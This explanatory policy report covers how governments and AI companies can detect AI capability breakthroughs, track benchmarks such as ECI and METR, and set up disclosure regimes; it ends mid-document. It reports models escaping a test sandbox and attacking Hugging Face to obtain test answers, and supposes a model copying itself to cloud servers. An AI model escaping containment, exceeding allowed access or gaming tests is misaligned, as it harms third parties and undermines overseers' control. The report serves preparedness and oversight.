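# Responding to AI breakthroughs: recognising them early and weighing security risks against benefits

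## What counts as an AI breakthrough and who has to respond

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then carry out many kinds of task, from writing software to answering scientific questions. Their developers cannot reliably predict what a new system will be able to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Some of those capabilities matter to national security, because a system that is good at finding mistakes in software can help attackers exploit them as well as help developers fix them. Responding to an AI breakthrough means noticing such an advance, checking that it is real, working out its consequences for security, weighing them against the civilian benefits and deciding what to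 do. This work falls mainly to a handful of companies and government offices.

### What the word means

A breakthrough is an advance that lets AI do something important that informed observers did not expect it to do yet, or did not expect it to do so well or so cheaply. A large advance that everyone expected is therefore not a breakthrough. It may still be dangerous, but institutions have had the chance to prepare for it. The British government gave unpredictability as a reason for founding its own testing body in 2023. Its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* lists research on keeping people safe from "fast and unpredictable progress in AI" among the institute's tasks.

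The definition of a breakthrough should include price, because a fall in price can matter as much as a new ability. Suppose an expert charges $10,000 to find a serious flaw in a widely used program, and then an AI model can do the same job for $100. The job was already possible, but anyone with $10,000 can now find a hundred flaws instead of one.

The definition also depends on whose expectations count, because a government can be badly surprised by something others already know about. A company's staff may watch an ability grow for months before outsiders hear of it, and a foreign government may never mention it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that other countries would keep secret any breakthrough in military technology that gave them a strategic advantage, so an absence of public news should not reassure anyone. The paper adds that the United States has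 almost no ability to forecast such breakthroughs.

### A model, a method or a discovery

People use "breakthrough" to mean a more capable model, a new method (including a cheaper way to reach an existing level of capability), or a discovery made by an AI system. These need different responses because what people can still control differs in each case.

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can decide who uses it and can switch it off. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, mentions that the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models also limited who could use them. If the danger turns out to be smaller than officials feared, the company can restore access.

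A method is harder to keep under control. A recent example is inference-time scaling, which lets a model use more computing power while it answers, so that it can work through intermediate steps before giving a result. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Any developer who reads about the technique can try it on their own model, and nobody can withdraw the idea. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more computing power in training, so an observer who tracked only the size of training runs would have underrated the newer systems.

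Cheaper training is similar. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If a new method cut the cost from $300 million to $30 million, many more organisations could afford to build one, and restricting the first company's model would not stop them. Responders can try to delay a method's spread before it is published, but afterwards they can only prepare for others to use it.

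Once a model has made a discovery, the model itself may hardly matter. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 US cybersecurity officials said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Switching off a model that has found a flaw in a cipher does not fix the flaw, and a person who learns of it may be able to exploit it without any AI. The cipher has to be replaced, and until then much depends on who learns of the flaw first. Many discoveries, such as the proof of a theorem with no practical use, need no security response.

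A single event can raise more than one of these problems. When a model finds a flaw in a cipher, the discovery is also evidence of the model's ability. Responders then need to keep knowledge of the flaw from spreading, assess the model, and estimate how soon someone else's model will find the same flaw.

### Dual use, frontier models and open weights

In export control, "dual use" describes items, including software, that have both civilian and military purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on trade in such items, and notes that other rules are broader, such as a US regulation on pathogen research that also covers effects on public health, crops and the environment. The broader sense suits AI better because the harm may come from a criminal as easily as from an army. A dual-use capability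 is therefore an ability that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The same findings can help maintainers repair the software or intruders break into it.

Export-control lists handle general-purpose AI models badly. The Centre for Future Generations explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement and the corresponding EU regulation cover software for developing weapons but exclude software that is generally available to the public. A general-purpose model that can help with a weapon does not fit neatly into either category. The US government has since tried selecting models by what they can do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a classified process to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered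 frontier models". The Congressional Research Service likens this to existing controls on sensors, lasers and avionics, with the large difference that developers take part in the government's review voluntarily.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model loses that label as better ones appear, but it keeps all its abilities. A rule that applied only to current frontier models would eventually stop covering models that were still dangerous.

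An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, anyone can download and run without asking the developer. Bengio and colleagues credit these models with significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with few resources. They also note that developers cannot recall the models, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that there may be nobody monitoring what users do. Once a developer has published the weights of a more capable model, responders can prepare for its use but cannot prevent it, much as with a published method.

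### The steps of a response

The work has a natural order, though in practice the steps overlap.

1. Notice: somebody sees a test result, a company's report or an incident that does not fit what they expected.
2. Confirm: people other than those who first reported the advance check that it is real.
3. Assess the security consequences: analysts work out who could now do what, and how soon.
4. Weigh the benefits: officials and companies estimate what patients, researchers, businesses and defenders would lose under each possible restriction.
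5. Decide: whoever has the authority chooses between doing nothing, limiting access, delaying publication, strengthening defences, or some mixture of these.
6. Warn: responders tell the people who can repair or protect something, and then everyone else.
7. Revise: they return to the decision as evidence comes in, and lift measures that have turned out to be unnecessary.

General emergency planning follows a similar course. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Chinese law divides emergency response into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes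 three phases for the United States. AI providers would first define which events count as incidents, then report them promptly so that a government agency can contain them, and finally improve their own security.

Neither scheme leaves much room for confirming the event or weighing its benefits. After an earthquake, nobody disputes that it happened, and there are no benefits to weigh. When a company reports that its new model can find flaws in software, it takes time to establish whether the claim is true and what benefits the model would bring.

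Some of that time is avoidable. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests imagining that an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers today. Planners can immediately ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. None of these questions requires a forecast of when this will happen.

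Several AI companies have adopted a partial solution, "if-then commitments", under which they will take stated measures if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability. The thresholds are the weak point. Mengesha and colleagues observe that published thresholds differ substantially between developers, that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one, and that disagreement on either point can block coordinated action.

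### Who responds

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind usually learn of a breakthrough first, because they train the models and test them before anyone else. The Washington Times (2025) reported testimony by Mitre, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, who asked what the US government would do if a leading company announced a model equal to a million top programmers "at the touch of a button". At present, an official responding to that announcement would depend heavily on what the company chose to say.

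The public bodies that appear most often are these:

- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its current name is NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.
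- The US National Security Agency, or NSA, gathers intelligence from foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under Executive Order 14409 it leads the classified testing of models' cyber capabilities. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, formerly the AI Security Center, works with industry on vulnerabilities in AI systems.
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, is the national cyber defence agency and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure.
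- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Cabinet Office, studies the risks of advanced AI for governments and develops and tests ways to reduce them.
- The European Commission's *European AI Office*, with more than 125 staff, can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information and corrective measures from their providers, and impose sanctions.

Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that the American names changed because the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts call the new term more aspirational than accurate. The new names do not mean that these offices deal only with a future, far stronger kind of AI.

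Their powers and resources differ a good deal. The EU's office has been able to enforce AI Act rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes it in late 2026 as a tiny division with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. Its staff report to the White House, an arrangement that has raised concerns about their independence. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report of plans to transfer three senior CAISI officials there.

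The NSA faces a different conflict because it both collects intelligence and defends networks. It has a use for an undisclosed flaw, but also a reason to get it repaired.

### Acting early and acting late

Bengio and colleagues call the basic difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Early evidence is weak partly because pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in ordinary use.

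Governments can't wait indefinitely for more evidence, because capabilities spread. In late 2025, open-weight models lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to that year's second update in the same series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A dangerous ability might, for example, reach open-weight models after ten months. If a company takes two months to notice and report it, outside testers take one month to confirm it, and a government takes three months to decide, four months remain for repairs before anyone can download a comparable model. If the government waits another six months for evidence, it will decide two months after that model is released. The real margin could be shorter, because a thief or a rival state doesn't have to wait for a public release, and a particular ability may spread faster than the general lag suggests.

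Responders can miss a real advance or react to a false one. Given evidence of the same quality, responders who set a lower bar for action will miss fewer real advances but react to more false ones.

Missing an advance leaves defenders unprepared when attackers acquire the ability. A government can miss one even while preparing hard for something similar. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the preparations did not account for the spread of disease by people without symptoms, which made the response to COVID-19 ineffective.

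A false alarm is a reported advance that turns out to be unreal or unimportant. Acting on one can keep a useful model from doctors or security teams, leave an unnecessary rule in place, and make the next warning less credible. Precautions can do less harm than this. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards instead of withholding them.

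People can also overreact to an advance that is real. The December 2026 US statement on cryptography said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the warnings still caused confusion. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts had no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they still said businesses should move quickly to new algorithms.

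## Watching public measures of AI progress

People outside the AI companies can recognise an unexpected advance only if they have first written down what they expect. They also need an indicator, a measurement taken regularly and checked for results that don't fit those expectations. *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that individual tests, or benchmarks, tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score close to full marks and the test can no longer tell them apart. Two other measures should last longer. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates how long a task a model can finish.

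### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, uses a method from educational testing. When two pupils sit different exams, an examiner can still compare them by estimating how hard each exam was together with how able each pupil is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from published and in-house test results. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

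Under the formula, a five-point gain raises an expected score of 50% to 74% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with a steep slope of 0.21, but only to 60% on WeirdML, a machine-learning test with a slope of 0.08. Old tests stop helping to distinguish models once scores approach 100%. ARC-AGI has a difficulty of about 145, so a model at 169 should score 99.3% and a model at 174 should score 99.8%, and a few ambiguous questions could hide that difference. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

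The record in November 2026 was 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give that score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A single overall score hides differences between a model's abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had 167. A rival index, the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reverses the two models' overall order, with 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Fable 5.1, according to the software company Vellum. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four scales instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

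For security work, an index of one subject is often more useful than a general one. *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a version of the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. The best closed models scored 171, and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, which put it six to seven months behind. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

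### METR's time horizon

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time, or more. As emptysqua.re's *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, METR paid people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then gave the same tasks to models.

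OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached nearly two hours that April. Over that period the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* estimates from newer data that it is growing tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Commenters on that post suspect measurement noise, because the 50% horizon has risen faster than the 80% horizon, though the two used to rise together.

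METR has had trouble settling the matter because it has too few hard tasks. Extrapolating from o3 to November 2026 gives a horizon of about 13 hours at the slower rate and more than 70 at the faster one. Yet most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a better set but reported that it, too, had relatively few tasks hard enough for the newest models. With so few, success or failure on one or two of them can change the estimate substantially. An observer should treat any horizon well beyond eight hours as a rough figure, and a sudden jump in it as a reason to look at other measures.

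### A worked example: from 169 to 174

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The record then rose from 169 to 174, but these figures alone don't show whether that was a break in the trend.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The previous record belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published test results on 9 September. If GPT-6 Astra was also released that day, the two models are 61 days apart, and the expected rise at the trend rate of 14 points a year is 14 × 61/365, or 2.3 points. The record rose by 5 points, 2.7 more than expected. If GPT-6 Astra was released a week earlier, the expected rise would still be only 2.6 points.

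The next step is to compare the excess with the margin of error. Epoch calculates a 90% interval for every score but did not include one for the 174 when it announced the record, so the margin has to be estimated roughly from other figures. Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166, and Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is the more capable model at 99%. If the error in the difference follows a bell curve, 99% means that the 3-point gap equals 2.33 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 1.3 points. If the same error applies to the difference between Fable 5.2 and Astra, the 90% range for the true rise is 2.9 to 7.1 points.

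The expected 2.3 lies just outside this range. But Epoch rounds its scores, so the gap of 3 could be nearly 4, and the range would then be 2.2 to 7.8, which includes 2.3. Scores also change after publication. Lee had Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, and by late October Epoch had them at 169 and 166. A revision of that size could erase the whole excess.

Comparing each model with the trend line is also better than comparing it with the last record, because the size of a jump depends on how far above or below the trend that record was. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150. Adding 14 points a year gives about 165 for 9 September 2026 and 168 for 9 November, which puts Astra about 4 points above the line and Fable 5.2 about 6 points above it. This suggests that any acceleration began before Fable 5.2. The result depends on GPT-5 having been a typical leading model for its date,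 and if it was weak, the line is too low.

Bogaart and colleagues also found Fable 5.2 above the earlier trend but cautioned that it was "just one data point". GPT-6.2 Astra, from another company, is now a second. Before calling this a break in trend, an observer should want the interval for the 174, several more leading models above the old line, and a similar jump on tests whose questions the developers could not have seen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes a statistical method for detecting an acceleration. The method assumes that the pace changed on a single date, but Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the paper, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The evidence in early December 2026 seems strong enough to justify asking the companies questions, but not to announce a new trend.

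### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, progress may accelerate, and the change could show up inside AI companies before it appears in any public score. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

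The rise is too large to dismiss, but the number is hard to interpret. A model from the same company may judge Claude's contribution generously, and the result depends on what counts as leading a piece of work. The share of the work also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)).

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's direct estimate that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. This can be consistent with the 26%, since Claude also helps with work that people lead. If progress depended only on the speed of research, a factor of 1.9 would raise it from 14 ECI points a year to about 27, or 4.4 points in 61 days, which is close to the observed 5. The match is suggestive at best, because progress also depends on computing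 power and two months is a short time.

Output figures are less informative. *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. That is a twelvefold increase in four months. If research went only about twice as fast, most of the extra code did not produce extra progress.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

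On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits as safeguards improve. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. As the model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which may be a word or part of a word. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next. Suppose a model gave four successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces.

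Measuring how well a model predicts text is useful to an observer because it takes little compute, the results change smoothly, and testers can use text written after the model's training, which the model cannot have memorised. Models divide text into pieces differently, so a fair comparison between them has to score prediction per character.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, publishing the company's own figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. This training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

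The objection that companies could game perplexity is strongest if it is used to set a limit, because a company could stay within the limit by training a model to predict text slightly worse while keeping its other skills. Companies have less reason to do this when perplexity is only one of several indicators, so published figures would still be useful. An unexpected fall in perplexity would suggest an advance in basic training, though the lack of one would show very little.

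### What forecasts add

A dated forecast with a number in it records what informed observers expected, so nobody can later claim to have seen an advance coming.

A change in a forecast may contain no new evidence. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", brought its dates forward sharply. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. An observer who has already taken such estimates into account should not count the new forecast as a second warning.

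Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published a contrary reading on the same day. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results people can verify, such as writing code that must pass a test, and open-ended ones. Benchmarks consist largely of verifiable tasks, so if this reading is right, the ECI could accelerate while AI improved more slowly at much of the work that matters.

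Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their ordinary work to see whether AI could automate it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Models did best at coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. When Hong repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

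The Remote Labor Index tests models on whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation and graphic design, where quality is partly a matter of judgement. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate rose more than sixfold in nine months, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, though even the best model still failed about five projects in six. Forecasters could test the two views against each other by predicting the next values of the ECI and the Remote Labor Index. If the gap between verifiable and open-ended work is widening, the ECI should rise without much of a rise in the Remote Labor Index.

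### What public measures miss

Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can show little or no further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models can attack software. Even a model twice as good could gain only two percentage points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and none on ExploitBench.

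High scores can also overstate ability, because developers may train a model for a particular test or because its training data contained the answers. Hong and colleagues compare training for a benchmark to coaching a pupil for the SAT. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the technology company noze, reports that Astra's score on the exploit benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when testers rebuilt it without historical vulnerabilities. The review also notes that OpenAI reported 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, while the people who measure scores on it reported 63%. One remedy is to test on newer material. Epoch's testers had models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly a decade old, and then its 2026 sequel. The best models did reasonably well at both, so they had probably not relied on memory alone.

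Public scores can also understate what restricted models can do. Anthropic's Fable models have safeguards against misuse that can interrupt a test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed roughly 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index to a weaker model, and that outsiders could not independently evaluate its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the later Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Public scores for Fable could therefore understate what Mythos can do in these two fields, which are the ones that worry security officials.

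Public measures miss unreleased models. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved a 2008 conjecture about quantum computing by its third day. Outsiders learned of the model's ability from the proof, and would have had to rely on the company's own reporting to learn of it earlier.

That proof was one of several in autumn 2026 that no benchmark covered. In October OpenAI's systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve approximately, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which researchers had based many other results. Most mathematics benchmarks cannot measure the ability to solve open problems, because they use problems with known answers so that testers can mark them. Observers can partly fill the gap by keeping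 a list of important open problems and asking specialists which solutions would affect security.

Finally, a record score does not show how much time or money it took to achieve. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Speed improved much more than the score did. Observers should therefore track the time and money needed to reach a fixed score as well as the highest score.

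### Setting an alert threshold in advance

An alert threshold is a measured value that obliges somebody to act once it is reached. Without one, each new result tends to look like a small step from the last. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about Anthropic's tests of biological risk. Graders estimated that the work people did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next threshold, and Mowshowitz asks how many days would have counted as crossing it.

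An office that watches the ECI could set a threshold as follows. Suppose leading models normally scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points, and measurement error has the standard deviation of 1.3 points estimated above. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1.3²), or 2.4 points. Suppose also that companies release ten leading models a year.

- With an alert at 1.5 standard deviations (3.6 points above the line), about 6.7% of ordinary releases would trigger it. The office should expect two false alarms every three years.
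- With an alert at 2 standard deviations (4.8 points), about 2.3% would, or roughly one false alarm every four years.

The higher threshold takes longer to reach. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, typical models would rise above the old line by 14 points a year. They would reach the lower threshold after about three months and the higher one after about four. An office can use both, with an easy response, such as extra tests, at 3.6 points and a more demanding one, such as briefing ministers, at 4.8.

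The office also has to decide which version of the data to use. Astra's revised score of 169 just passes the lower threshold on the line drawn from GPT-5, while its earlier score of 166 falls well short. The simplest rule is to check again whenever Epoch revises a score.

No single indicator is enough, so the office would write down several thresholds, each with its first action. The levels here are illustrations.

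| Measure | Latest value | Alert level | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record | 174 (November 2026) | 3.6 points above trend | Get the margin of error and run private tests |
| Best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index | 160 (October 2026) | 165, the score of Claude Mythos Preview | Tell network defenders that anyone can download a comparable model |
| Remote Labor Index | 16.1% (July 2026) | One release doubles the record | Try the model on the office's own work |
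| Share of Anthropic's research led by Claude | 26% (August 2026) | 50% | Ask Anthropic for its grading method and underlying data |

A model can become capable of a serious attack before it reaches even a sensible alert threshold. In an offline experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Its cyber score was 160, five points below the alert level in the table. An office worried about a particular attack should therefore have someone test models for it directly, and use the index to decide which models to test first.

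## Getting early reports from the companies that build AI

A government office can test only the models it has access to, and AI companies use their strongest models internally before they release them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains how it happened. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models escaped their closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they reasoned it might hold the answers to the test.

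Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes of this kind by then, and KQED notes that other developers may have had them too. Governments therefore depend on companies to report what they see, and anyone writing a reporting rule has to decide what triggers the duty to report.

### What should trigger a report

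A rule can require a report when a company uses a certain amount of computing power, when a model shows a certain capability, or when an incident occurs.

Reporting based on computing power gives the earliest notice, because a company plans a training run before it starts. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations (single calculations) and a company spreads 4 × 10^26 evenly over 100 days. It crosses the threshold on day 25, so officials can hear of the model 75 days before training ends. They learn that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. A computing threshold also misses advances that come from better methods. If a new technique produces the same model with a fifth of the operations, the total is 8 × 10^25 and the company doesn't have to report it. Gains from letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer don't count either. A company could also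 stop just short of the threshold, though few would give up a better model to avoid reporting.

Responders want to know what a model can do. A capability trigger takes effect when somebody runs a test, which happens after training starts but can still be months before release. It misses any capability that nobody tests for, and a company can avoid it by testing less or by arguing that a result falls short of the definition. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, interviewed 66 experts and found wide agreement that current definitions are too vague. They expect this vagueness to lead some companies to report everything to avoid liability, and others to hold back because they doubt that the law protects the information they share.

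Reports triggered by incidents arrive later than those from other triggers, and they miss any ability that has not yet caused trouble. A company that monitors its models poorly will also find fewer incidents to report. But incidents can expose behaviour that no test looked for. For example, while measuring its models' hacking skill, OpenAI learned that they would attack an outside company to get a better score.

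The best arrangement would probably use computing power to decide which companies have to test their models, and the models' capabilities to decide most of what those companies have to report. Incident reports would reveal some of what the tests missed.

### The coordinated disclosure proposal

O’Brien and colleagues built their proposal around capability. They borrowed from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice in which a person who finds a flaw in software privately tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities would treat a model's dangerous ability in much the same way. It has three roles:

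- **Finders** notice the capability. Most would be the developers' own testers, but outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers could also report.
- **A coordinator** receives the reports, sorts them and forwards the important ones. The proposal would have Congress give this job to a government office. It considers four candidates: CISA, the US AI Safety Institute (as CAISI was then called), an office in the Department of Energy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.
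- **Defenders** can reduce the harm. They include government agencies, AI companies, the firms that rent out computing power, and specialists such as companies that make DNA to order.

The proposal gains time only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. The coordinator therefore has to control who learns what, and in which order.

Suppose that in March a company tests a half-trained model on copies of the control software that water utilities use. The model breaks into 12 of 20 systems, where its predecessor managed one. Adapted from a scenario in the proposal, the report would travel like this:

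1. The company restricts access to the model, strengthens its security and sends the coordinator a short report on the test and the result.
2. The coordinator checks that this really is a matter of cybersecurity and forwards the report to CISA, the lead agency for attacks on infrastructure.
3. CISA has government testers repeat the test. They get a similar result, and CISA alerts the National Security Council, which advises the president.
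4. Officials ask other developers with models of similar size to run the same test, to find out whether the ability is already widespread.
5. The company and the agencies use the model to find flaws in water systems, and the software's makers repair them.

In the proposal's version, a rival state develops a comparable model a year later but achieves very little with it, because the defenders have already repaired the major flaws. The system is meant to produce this outcome, but the outcome depends on utilities installing the repairs within the year, which no reporting system can ensure.

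### Objections to the proposal

The report about the water systems would be valuable to an attacker, and every new recipient could leak it. If each organisation has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the coordinator collect only the information it needs for sorting, and classify it by sensitivity. Most utilities could receive the repairs without hearing about the model. With these precautions, the risk of leaks seems tolerable, since utilities would otherwise find out from an attack.

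The number of reports looks manageable at first. The proposal estimates that the office would receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, or at most about four each working day, with a budget of about $8 million for 15 staff. Most early reports would come from five to ten companies, but the public could send many more of lower quality. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted senders an electronic signature that marks their reports as urgent. The estimate dates from 2024, when models had fewer abilities worth reporting, so the upper figure of 1,000 reports may now be too low.

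Companies may keep a result to themselves because they fear that officials will leak trade secrets or that a report will damage their reputation. Confirming a capability can also be illegal, for example if the only way to show that a model has designed a controlled drug is to make the drug. The proposal would offer legal protection to those who report. This protection is worth having, but it should cover only the act of reporting. If it also covered the conduct reported, a company could escape liability for carelessness by describing it to the coordinator.

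The hardest objection to answer seems to be that defenders may do nothing. Under the proposal, the president or Congress would name a lead agency for each kind of risk, which would at least settle who is responsible. But some capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, fit no existing agency, and the coordinator would have to handle those itself. Even a well-chosen agency can read the water report and take no action. Requiring the agency to record its decision and reasons within a fixed time would partly address this.

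All of this takes for granted that tests can detect the capability in the first place, an assumption that O’Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

### What American law requires

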